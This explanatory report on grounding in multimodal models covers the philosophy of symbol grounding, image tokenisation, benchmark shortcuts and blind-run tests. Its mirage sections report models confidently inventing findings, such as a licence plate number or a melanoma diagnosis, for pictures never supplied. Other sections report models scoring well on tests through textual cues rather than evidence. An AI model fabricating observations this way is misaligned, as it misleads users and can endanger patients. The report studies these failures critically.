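# Grounding failures in multimodal models: shortcuts, misaligned reference and errors over time

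## What grounding means, and how a model takes in pictures, sound and video

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes text together with images, audio or video and answers in text. When a user shows one a photograph of ripe bananas and asks what colour they are, it answers "yellow", which is correct but doesn't come from the picture. The model would probably give the same answer to the same question if the photograph showed a parked car, because written English describes bananas as yellow far more often than as any other colour.

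Suglia, Konstas and Lemon (2023) report in *Visually Grounded Language Learning* that the first release of the Visual Question Answering dataset, a 2015 collection of images with questions about them, had a bias that let a system answer from one of the two inputs alone, or from a few words of the question. Other researchers then had to rebalance it. Xie and Alanwar (2026) say in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that models that take images and text still often answer without using the image. They also saw a similar problem while training a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A visual tag in every training frame identified the task, but the policy never learned to use it because it could already fit the data using the instruction.

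Grounding is the usual name for the link missing in these cases. The word came to AI from an older, ongoing argument about whether a computer's symbols can mean anything at all.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning of their own, given that the program handles them purely by their shapes. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese, as a first language, from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each word the learner looks up is defined by more Chinese words. The learner can become very good at predicting which shapes follow which and still never find out that one of them means "horse". A person can understand the program's output, but the meaning then comes from that person and not from the program.

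His own solution was to tie some of the symbols to the senses and define the rest in terms of those. If a learner has connected "horse" and "stripes" to things it has seen, then defining "zebra" as a horse with stripes grounds that word too, and the learner could recognise a zebra on first meeting one. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad repeats that a definition can ground a new word only when the words in the definition are already grounded for that learner.

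Text-only large language models turn each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers, rather than manipulating symbols in Harnad's sense. Training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts close together. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that vectors have the same difficulty as symbols, which they call the vector grounding problem. The arithmetic relates vectors to other vectors, much as the dictionary relates words to other words, and one can still ask how any of the vectors comes to be about horses.

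### Five senses of one word

Some of the confusion around the problem is verbal. Coelho Mollo and Millière found researchers using "grounding" for five different relations.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kicked ball, the movement of kicking |
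| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried", "male" |
| Communicative | What a speaker meant and what the listener took from it | Asking someone to repeat a garbled sentence |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of facts | MYCIN, a 1970s program that checked a patient's symptoms against a base of medical rules |

On their view, only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because every other sense of grounding ties one representation to another and leaves open how either relates to the world. (They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.) This objection matters most for sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's own remedy and is roughly what an image encoder adds to a language model. Linking the vector for "dog" to vectors computed from photographs of dogs is useful in many ways, but someone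 who doubted that the word vector was about dogs can raise the same doubt about the image vectors.

### Do pictures give a model reference?

To settle the doubt, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories on which a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. The state must meet two conditions. First, it must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. This is not enough, because every effect carries information about its cause, and smoke represents nothing. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. This history gives the state a function, which makes it possible for the state to be wrong. For example, neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, where people see the outline of a triangle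 that nobody has drawn, those neurons respond to edges that are not there. The response counts as an error only because the neurons have the function of detecting edges.

On this argument, pictures are not necessary for reference, because people can pass on information about the world to each other. Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, yet people can think about uranium because a chain of testimony connects them to someone who has. A language model trained on human text is one more link in that chain. The history condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next word is a task about text. To meet it, the 2023 paper points to fine-tuning with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by truthfulness, among other things, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Success at that stage depends partly on facts about the world, so training can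 select internal states because they track those facts.

Pictures are also not sufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. If millions of people had the implant and a model were trained to predict the next few seconds of their recordings, that model would be as well grounded as anything could be in the sensorimotor sense. But it would have learned by the same method as a text model, predicting the next item in a stream that people produced by living in the world. It would have more information about the world's structure than a text model, but that is a difference of degree. Whether its states refer to anything would still depend on what its training selected them for.

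*The Vector Grounding Problem* has changed since 2023, though its conclusion has not. The first version relied mainly on fine-tuning and, to a lesser extent, on tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. In the June 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière added that pre-training on text may be enough by itself in limited domains, and cited studies of models' internal states as evidence. The clearest case is a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game, which can develop internal states that encode the position on the board and causally affect its output. The journal version (2026) states the two conditions at the start and concludes that language models can meet both "even without multimodality or embodiment". In a blog post on that version, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that pixel input is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They add that vision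 is more than an extra input for some recent robot models, which learn from images, language and action together, so that training keeps certain visual states because they help the robot act successfully.

Most of the opposition concerns necessity. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the statistics of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its "coconut" means nothing. Bender and Koller expected a request for instructions on building a coconut catapult to expose the octopus. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that current language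 models often handle such requests plausibly, and in their retelling the castaways may never notice the switch. Their reply refutes the prediction but not the claim about meaning, which does not depend on how fluent the octopus is.

Other researchers think models can learn more about meaning from text than Bender and Koller allow. As Xie and Alanwar summarise them, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill locate meaning in the relations among a system's internal states, which would let a model learn important parts of it from text. Anders Søgaard holds that even reference is probably learnable from raw text, because the deeper statistics of which words occur together are stable across languages and modalities. He and two colleagues found some support for this when they compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. A simple linear mapping could align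 the two kinds of vector space, and the match was closer in larger models.

Either view would give Coelho Mollo and Millière half of their conclusion more easily, but they reject both. Against Piantadosi and Hill, they object that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, so something outside the network has to pick out the one that fits this world. Against Søgaard, they object that mappings between two sets of objects are trivially easy to find, so matching structure supports reference only with causal contact and the right history behind it. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend on history, which is the target of the newest criticism. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument and denies that language models satisfy it.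 It argues that pre-training yields states that represent statistics of co-occurrence, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human *beliefs*. The people who rank a model's answers do reward what they believe, so where belief and fact differ, the training will follow belief. A defender could answer that human testimony has the same weakness, yet nobody concludes from it that schoolchildren's thoughts about uranium are about their teachers. This dispute leaves the question of necessity open.

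The claim that sensory input is not sufficient for grounding looks much safer than the claim that it is necessary, and it is the one that matters for multimodal models. Someone who agrees with Harnad that meaning needs sensory contact can still accept that giving a model pixels does not guarantee that contact. Images can still help. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Othello moves together with images of the board. It predicted moves better than models with a single kind of input, and its internal representations were more robust to irrelevant changes.

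### The working sense

The tests in the rest of this report use a more modest definition. An answer is *grounded* when it depends on the part of the input that it is about, and changes when that part changes in a relevant way. If the question is about the colour of a cup, the answer should change when the cup is repainted but not when the wall behind it is repapered. If the answer changes with the wallpaper, the model is relying on the wrong part of the picture.

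Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, built a small, clean version of such a test. They trained models from scratch on transcripts of adults and children talking, in which notes describe the scene. Every word received two unrelated codes, one for its appearance in a scene note and one for its appearance in speech, so that "book" the object and "book" the spoken word looked as different to the model as "book" and "rain". Any connection between the codes had to come from training. The researchers then gave a model a context such as a child asking for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this", and measured the probability of "book" as the next spoken word. For comparison they swapped the object for another, such as a toy, and measured the probability of "book" again. Their score for a word $v$ is the average of

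$$\log \frac{P(v \mid \text{context with the matching object})}{P(v \mid \text{context with a different object})}$$

over ten contexts and 99 substitute objects. Suppose the probability is 0.20 with the book present and 0.05 with the toy. The ratio is 4 and the score, in natural logarithms, about 1.4. If the object makes no difference the score is zero.

The scores were reliably positive, by more than simple co-occurrence could explain. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to the middle layers, where particular attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier in the sequence) carried information about the object forward to the point of prediction. The pattern recurred when they replaced the scene notes with real photographs, but it did not appear in an older recurrent design that compresses the past into a single running summary. The results show that ordinary next-word training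 can produce the dependence. However, the models were small, with at most 18 layers, and the score is an average, so one would need to check separately whether a given answer from a large commercial model has it.

Neither passing nor failing such tests settles the philosophical question. The imaginary sensorigraph model would pass easily, since its predictions of what a person says next would change with what the person is looking at, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this establishes reference. And if the testimony argument is sound, a model's word "banana" can refer to bananas even when its answer about a particular photograph does not depend on that photograph. Experimenters can measure grounding in the working sense because it concerns only one answer and one input.

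### From pixels to the next word

A model receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. A common kind of encoder, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches. If the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, there are 256 patches of 588 numbers each. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information from different patches, so the vector for a bit of yellow fruit skin comes to reflect the stalk beside it and the table underneath.

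The encoder's training affects what those vectors preserve. Many encoders learn by matching images to captions, which favours details that captions tend to mention. Wu and colleagues chose DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, so that no language could leak into the visual side of their experiment.

The encoder's vectors have the wrong length and layout for the language model, so a small network then converts them in a step called projection. In LLaVA, a widely copied open design, this network is a two-layer perceptron, which is two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step in between. Each patch becomes a vector of the same length as a word's vector. Engineers call these vectors visual tokens, although, as Wu and colleagues point out, they vary continuously and match no entry in any vocabulary.

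The language model then receives one long sequence, the 256 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question. (Some designs feed the picture in through additional attention layers instead.) From the whole sequence it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

$$P(\text{next token} \mid h_1, \dots, h_{256}, t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

where the $h$'s come from the picture and the $t$'s from the text. It picks a likely token, say "yellow", adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

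This probability is conditioned on the picture, but the formula does not require it to vary with the picture. If every possible set of $h$'s gives the same distribution over answers, the model is blind to the picture on that question, whatever its encoder has extracted. Training does not rule this out, because it adjusts the model to make the correct next token more probable, and when the question's wording has already made that token probable, the picture can add little. Xie and Alanwar's unlearned tag is an example of the same effect.

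Sound is handled similarly. Software usually converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. An audio encoder turns short stretches of the spectrogram into vectors, and a projection fits these to the language model. Video enters as a limited number of still frames, each handled much like a photograph, with position codes to mark their order. Xie and Alanwar note that most multimodal systems convert images and audio into tokens before a language model processes them. The language model therefore works on a single sequence of vectors, although it has been trained on far more text than anything else.

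### Shortcuts and chance

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, published by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in 2020, named a pattern found across machine learning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions become harder or more realistic. One of its examples is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach, because grass had been an excellent predictor of cows. This report uses the term for a cue that lets a model predict the right answer on a dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test. For example, a model asked the colour of the bananas in a picture can use the word "bananas" alone to answer "yellow".

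Models can also use the picture as a shortcut. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, a robot policy completed the instructed task on 97% of trials in a scene where only the written instruction identified the task. In scenes whose layout identified the task, the same architecture completed the instructed task on 0% of trials when the instruction and the layout disagreed. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%. The policy could therefore follow instructions, but did not do so in scenes whose layout identified the task. When the instruction and the layout disagreed, a second family of policies completed the instructed task on 28% of episodes and neither task on 42%, which suggests that the training recipe matters. Success on one set of test items is therefore weak evidence of success on a set where another cue is available.

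Interpreting a test score requires knowing its chance level, the score expected from random guessing. This is 25% for questions with four options and 50% for yes-or-no questions. Scoring rules can lower it. If a test presents yes-or-no questions in pairs and gives credit only when both answers are right, the chance level is 25%. On small tests, guessers can beat chance by luck. With 200 yes-or-no questions, a guesser will score 55% or better about one time in eleven. Uneven answer keys can also inflate scores. If "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions, a system that always answers "yes" scores 70% without reading any of them.

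A score above chance therefore shows only that a model has used something informative in its input. That might be the picture, the phrasing of the question, or the fact that some answers are correct more often than others.

The following sections cover three kinds of failure. The first is *unused input*, where the visual or audio tokens are in the sequence but don't affect the answer, as with the bananas. In a related failure, the mirage, a model confidently describes a picture that nobody supplied. The second is *wrong referent*, where the model uses the input but describes the cup to the right of the lamp when asked about the one on the left, or attributes a voice to the wrong speaker. The third is *lost time*, where a model identifies everything in a video correctly but gets wrong what happened first, how long it took or what caused what.

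## How a model can answer without using the picture

Training rewards a multimodal model for giving the correct answer a high probability, whether or not the model uses the picture. The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the question is "What color are the bananas?" and the correct answer is "yellow", a model that gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 has a lower loss than one that gives it 0.5, even if it only read the word "bananas" and ignored the fruit in the picture.

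### What the picture is worth in training

A picture can still lower the loss, and information theory gives the exact amount. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. Someone who knows only the question is left with some uncertainty about the answer, the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q)$. Someone who also sees the image is left with $H(A \mid Q, V)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

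$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

and it is the most that the image can add. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that it is also the gap in average loss between the best possible model and the best model that ignores every image. Average loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The best possible model matches the frequencies of answers given both question and image, and its loss is $H(A \mid Q, V)$. A model that ignores images can only match the frequencies given the question, so its loss is $H(A \mid Q)$.

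Suppose that 90% of the bananas people ask about are yellow and 10% are green, and that the photograph always settles which. A model that answers "yellow" every time scores 90%. If it assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its average loss in bits is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47.$$

If 90% of bananas are yellow and the rest are green, using the photograph can reduce a model's average loss from 0.47 bits per question to zero. If the two colors were equally common, a model using only the text would score 50%, and the photograph could reduce its loss by a full bit. At 99% yellow, the reduction would be only 0.08 bits. The reduction is also much smaller for a yellow banana (0.15 bits) than for a green one (3.3 bits), so about 70% of the incentive to use the photograph comes from the 10% of bananas that are green.

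Real datasets vary about as much as these invented ones. When Ahmed and colleagues ran five commercial and open models on ten collections of questions, with and without the pictures, the accuracy gained from the pictures ranged from 1 percentage point on one collection to 77 on another. (Accuracy is only a rough guide to bits.)

The proof doesn't establish whether models actually ignore pictures. Whenever the image is useful, ignoring it is slightly worse than using it, so a perfect training run would learn to use it. Ahmed and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why real training might not. The language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before it receives its first picture, so the text route starts close to its best. Once that route accounts for most of the answers, little error remains for the visual route to learn from. This hypothesis is plausible and fits the unlearned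 visual tag that Xie and Alanwar found in their robot policy, but it isn't part of the proof.

Training leaves a second gap. The examples almost never include a missing picture or a picture of the wrong thing, so the loss puts no constraint on what the model does in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it fills in the picture it would expect:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv.$$

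Here $\varnothing$ is the absent image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to each possible image $v$ given the question $q$. The formula assumes that the model averages its answers over the pictures that usually come with such a question, which for bananas are mostly pictures of yellow ones. If $\hat{p}$ matches the training data, this average is exactly the answer that a pure language prior would give, so experimenters can't tell from the answer alone whether the model filled in a typical picture or used the typical answer directly.

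One of their experiments shows how ordinary training can make the problem worse. They took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further only on questions paired with their correct pictures. Before this training, the model answered as if the picture supported the question on 44.7% of test items with a blank or wrong picture. Afterwards it did so on 96.4%, including every item with a blank picture. Its accuracy on correct pictures rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, so that measure alone would have shown only an improvement. Part of the effect may come from the format of the training answers, which had a median length of three tokens, too short to mention that the picture is blank. Instructing the original model to answer directly, with no extra training, raised its rate to 89.9%.

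### Kinds of shortcut

The best-known shortcut is the language prior, the answer that a question's text alone makes likely. In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in the first Visual Question Answering dataset. They rebalanced the dataset by pairing many questions with a second, similar picture that had a different answer.

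In multiple-choice tests, the answer options also provide clues. The correct option is often longer or more specific than the others, and wrong options often contain words like "always" and "never". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, trained a program to choose from the options without seeing the question or the picture, although it was told which dataset each item came from. It scored 57.8% on one medical test where random guessing would score 20%.

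Other text in the prompt can also let a model answer without the picture. Medical questions usually include a patient history, and if the history mentions thirty years of coal mining, a model with medical knowledge can name a coal-dust disease without the X-ray. A doctor would use the history too, so Wang and colleagues treat such a detail as a shortcut only where it lets a model bypass the evidence the question is supposed to test.

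A dataset also has regularities throughout, because the same people or software wrote all of it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro questions from two medical tests with the pictures removed. Its accuracy rose when they added a sentence naming the test. The name contains no information about any patient, so it must have helped the model use something it had learned about that test.

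A model may also answer without using the picture because it saw the test question in training and can recall the answer. Public test items end up on web pages that companies use to train their models. The radiology test VQA-RAD, for example, takes its material from MedPix, a free online database of medical images and cases that any web crawler can reach. This shows exposure, but it doesn't show that a given model memorised anything. It is hard for anyone outside the company to tell whether a model recalled a leaked item or relied on a well-learned pattern.

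Pictures can also contain shortcuts. An arrow pointing at a lesion, for example, shows a model where to look. Wang and colleagues counted 4,970 hand-made marks or overlays among 13,940 medical images. When they erased such marks from 200 items, some models' scores fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. Other models' scores fell very little, even though those models had mentioned the arrows just as readily in their explanations.

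### What single cues are worth

Wang and colleagues collected 7,706 questions from six medical tests and withheld different parts of the input. The scores below are averages over 13 configurations of open models.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Picture and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

The second row is a blind run, in which the model gets the question but not the picture, and it recovers most of the full score. In the other rows, adding the picture to the options alone raises accuracy by 14 points, so the pictures do carry information. The gain is less than 9 points when the model also has the question, because the text had already supplied much of what the models could get from the picture.

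To measure the effect of individual cues, the researchers edited the items without changing the picture or the correct answer. GPT-5.4 proposed minimal changes, such as lengthening a wrong option until the correct one no longer stood out. Then 17 model configurations answered the original and edited versions 20 times each. Removing the length cue from 306 items lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Removing absolute or conspicuous wording from the wrong options of 101 items lowered it by 3.5 points, and removing cues of location or direction from another 101 items lowered it by 4.8 points.

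An edit might lower scores just by making an item harder, so Wang and colleagues checked which wrong options the models chose. In the length experiment, models chose the lengthened wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. Greater difficulty alone would have spread the extra errors across the wrong options, so this is good evidence that the models favored the option because of its length. It isn't conclusive, because the extra words may also have made the option more medically plausible.

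These effects are real but too small to explain a blind score of 54%. Most of that score presumably comes from applying medical knowledge to the clinical text. A model that knows medicine can therefore do well on a medical picture test with little help from the pictures.

*MedQA-MM* is also the name of the 1,000-question test that the team built by filtering and repairing items from three of the collections. Accuracy from the question and options alone falls to 5.2% on this test. At least two of the three source collections offer five options per question, where guessing would earn 20%, so the 5.2% reflects the removal of items that models could answer without the picture and doesn't measure ability. Accuracy is only 26.6% with everything supplied, but that figure doesn't isolate poor vision. Of 70 errors that the researchers sorted by main cause, 29 came from faults in the item or its data,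 the largest single class.

### A text-only model beats radiologists

Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can do well on a chest X-ray test by learning patterns in the dataset, without seeing any X-rays. The test, ReXVQA, has about 696,000 four-option questions. They trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

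Leaked test items are an unlikely explanation, because the base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA. But the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the radiologists were apparently just reading X-rays. The result shows that the wording of ReXVQA questions predicts their answers well enough for a model without the picture to beat an expert who has it, but it doesn't show who is better at radiology. Asadi and colleagues suspect that some of these patterns come from language models that helped write the test material. A multimodal model that has never trained on ReXVQA questions may be much less able to exploit them, so the experiment establishes that the shortcut exists but not how far other models rely on it.

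### Describing pictures that nobody sent

In the tests so far, models chose from a set of answers, but Asadi and colleagues also tested what models say when a question plainly needs a picture and none is provided. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from brain scans to birds and licence plates. The researchers sent each question as text alone, with no instructions and no hint that a picture was missing, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to a few ambiguous questions. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

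Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with the anatomical details a textbook would list.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Many evaluations include an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", and most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time when that line was added. The companies' consumer chat products detected the missing picture more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers typed "Number of attachments: 1" above the question.

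In medicine, the invented findings leaned towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times each to describe and diagnose a non-existent skin photograph, heart trace, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology slide. "Normal" was among the most common single results, but the diseases together clearly outnumbered it, and urgent ones such as melanoma and a major type of heart attack were common. Ahmed and colleagues suggest, in line with their formula, that a model defaults to an abnormal picture because pictures get into medical collections by showing something noteworthy. The prompt probably contributed too, since it mentioned an attachment and included the question "what is your final diagnosis?", which implies that there is something to diagnose. The skew also comes from a single model, and GPT-5 invented a clear pair of lungs when given an ordinary Phantom-0 question about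 a chest X-ray. An invented normal finding could also harm a patient, for example if an upload fails and the model confidently reports "no abnormality".

### Later models, and the effect of asking

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, some of them newer, on a related failure. Their 19,004 items pair each question with its correct picture, a black picture, a picture of the same kind, such as another X-ray, or something altogether different. The first prompt asked only for a direct answer or the letter of an option. The second asked the model to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank before answering. The table gives the share of blank and unrelated pictures that each model let through, meaning that it answered without expressing uncertainty under the first prompt, or classified the picture as related under the second. (The published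 rates divide by all items, including those with the correct picture, so they can't exceed 75%. The table rescales them.)

| Model | Direct answer | Classify the picture first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 79% |

These are not Phantom-0 scores, and a bare "B" in response to a black picture doesn't describe anything. Even so, the gap between the columns is large. The stronger models can usually tell that a picture is wrong but don't say so when the prompt leaves no place for it, while the weaker models mostly can't tell. A low rate in the second column doesn't prove that a model perceives pictures well. Phi-3.5-Vision accepted few bad pictures only because it called nearly every picture unrelated, including the correct ones.

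The choice of prompt and scoring rule can change which models look better. In Miah and colleagues' data, the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5-VL both have a mirage rate of 98% under the direct prompt. Ahmed and colleagues, who drew on the same ten source collections, found 45% for the small version and 28% for the large one. Their judge did not count an answer as a mirage if it described what the wrong picture actually showed. They also found that the "visual evidence" wording lowered the small model's rate from 44.7% to 31.2%, although it had raised the rates on Phantom-0. A likely reason is that their items always included a picture, so the instruction could prompt the model to look at it. Phantom-0 items had no picture, so the instruction only implied that one existed. A mirage rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the judge and the kind of evidence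 that was missing.

### Acting as if, or guessing

Test builders have screened out questions that don't need their picture by telling a model that the picture is gone and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the picture out without telling the model. In what they call mirage mode, GPT-5.1 received the usual test instructions and the question, but no picture. In guess mode, the instructions also included the sentence "However, the image has been removed for this question," and the model had to give its best guess and write down its reason.

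Guess mode scored lower than mirage mode on all three tests Asadi and colleagues tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, mirage mode did better in 23 subjects, guess mode in five, and two were level. The model has the same information about the question in both conditions, so the researchers infer that it has two modes of operation. They argue that in guess mode, the model treats its answer as a guess and reasons conservatively from the question, while in mirage mode, it proceeds as if it had a picture and also draws on hidden patterns in the test.

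There are simpler explanations. The word "guess" may make the model decline to answer some questions, which then count as wrong. The second condition also requires the model to write a reason, which could by itself change the answer. Its prompt is confusing too, because it first tells the model to answer from the image and then says that the image has been removed. If part of the blind score comes from memorised test items, an unusual prompt may also disrupt recall that a standard one would trigger.

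Miah and colleagues make the caution reading more credible by showing that one extra request can turn the same model from answering nearly everything to rejecting most bad pictures. But they didn't test guessing, and caution alone wouldn't explain a lower score if the model still chose an option every time. Counting refusals would help a good deal, as would adding a third condition in which the prompt requests a written reason but doesn't mention the missing picture. For now, the evidence for two modes is one model's behaviour under two prompts that differ in several ways. Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

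Under any of these readings, if telling a model to guess lowers its blind score, a test builder who uses that instruction to screen questions will keep some that models can answer without the picture.

### False pictures inside the model

All these experiments remove or replace the picture, so they do not show that models ignore pictures in general. A model may invent a picture when it has none and still use a real one when given it. Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study damning and took it as a sign of how far these systems are from general intelligence. The study's first author was more measured in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, where he said that the models "are very good at interpreting images". The paper also states that it does not claim models never use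 pictures, and the 9 points that the picture added in Wang and colleagues' experiment support his view.

It is hard to tell from a model's answer to a particular question whether it used the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They proposed that a model can answer without relying on the picture in two ways. It may answer from the wording and form no visual content, which they call textual bias, or it may form false visual content internally and answer from that, which they call a spurious image.

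The researchers labelled each answer by having the model answer the question with the picture and again without it. If the two answers agree and use mostly the same words, the answer given with the picture counts as mirage-like. If the model says it can't answer when the picture is missing, the answer given with the picture counts as properly visual. The researchers dropped unclear cases. They also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times, then matched wordings of the same question that produced different labels. Each matched pair shares a picture and nearly all its meaning. On these pairs they trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the label from the numbers inside the model as it processes the picture, question and answer.

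Linear probes trained on the matched pairs scored 65–75% for Ovis and 57–72% for Qwen in the main internal pathway of the language model, depending on the test. Chance is 50%, since there are two balanced classes. Probes found no detectable signal in the vision encoder or the projection, which suggests that the difference arises after the picture has reached the language model. A control classifier trained only on the words of the responses did worse in every case, by 1 to 13 points. Where the gap was smallest, the probe found hardly anything that the words don't already reveal. A further probe used the change in the model's internal state when the picture was added and scored 71–97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels themselves came from comparing answers with and without the picture.

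The case for two mechanisms rests on differences between tests. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, the radiology test. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like answers there were to questions that a person couldn't answer from text, against 50–58% on the two other tests. The team also measured how much the question helps the model, with a score they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing),$$

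where $a^*$ is the correct answer and $Q_\varnothing$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". For Ovis the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on the medical test MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the correct answer *less* likely. If the text doesn't help and the model still gives the same answer with and without the picture, Ben-Levi and colleagues reason, it is probably working from a false picture.

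A model can give the same answer with and without a picture even if it hasn't imagined one. VQA-RAD, for example, has many yes-or-no questions, and a model that answers "no" by default will give the same answer either way. A more serious problem is that the method can label an answer mirage-like even when the model used the picture. A model that carefully inspects a photograph of yellow bananas answers "yellow", but it gives the same answer without the photograph. We would expect the two answers to match whenever the picture is typical, so some of the "mirages" may be answers that the model based on the picture.

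Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis, acknowledging that their labels are heuristic and their evidence is correlational. The distinction is worth testing because the remedies would differ. Removing verbal clues from training data should reduce textual bias, but it may not help when a model forms its own internal picture. A decisive test would change the suspected internal state directly and check whether the answer changes.

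## Tests that remove, hide or change the picture

Anyone who can send a model a picture and a question can also send the same question with the picture missing, partly covered or altered, and compare the answers. Unlike editing a model's internal state, this doesn't require access to its internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. These comparisons take little effort, and most of the evidence on whether models use pictures comes from them, but their results are easy to misread.

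### The blind run

The experimenter first runs the model on the full test and records its accuracy, then runs it again with the same instructions, questions and answer options but without the pictures. The model must still pick an answer to every question, and the experimenter scores both runs with the same answer key. The same procedure works for sound and video, and with video the experimenter can also shuffle the frames.

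Small choices in the second run affect the score. Asadi and colleagues kept their prompts word for word, so a model without an image still had to answer "based on the microscopy image" and select exactly one option. Forcing a choice keeps refusals from counting as errors. The prompts also didn't mention that the picture was missing, and GPT-5.1 scored lower when a prompt did. They did name the test, which had raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy in a separate experiment, so a neutral prompt would probably give somewhat lower blind scores. One setting differed between the runs because OpenAI's model sometimes fell into endless loops at high reasoning effort. It ran at high effort with pictures and medium effort without them, which made no significant difference on the tests the team checked.

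### The mirage score and its flaw

To summarise the two runs in one number, Asadi and colleagues divide one accuracy by the other:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}} \times 100\%.$$

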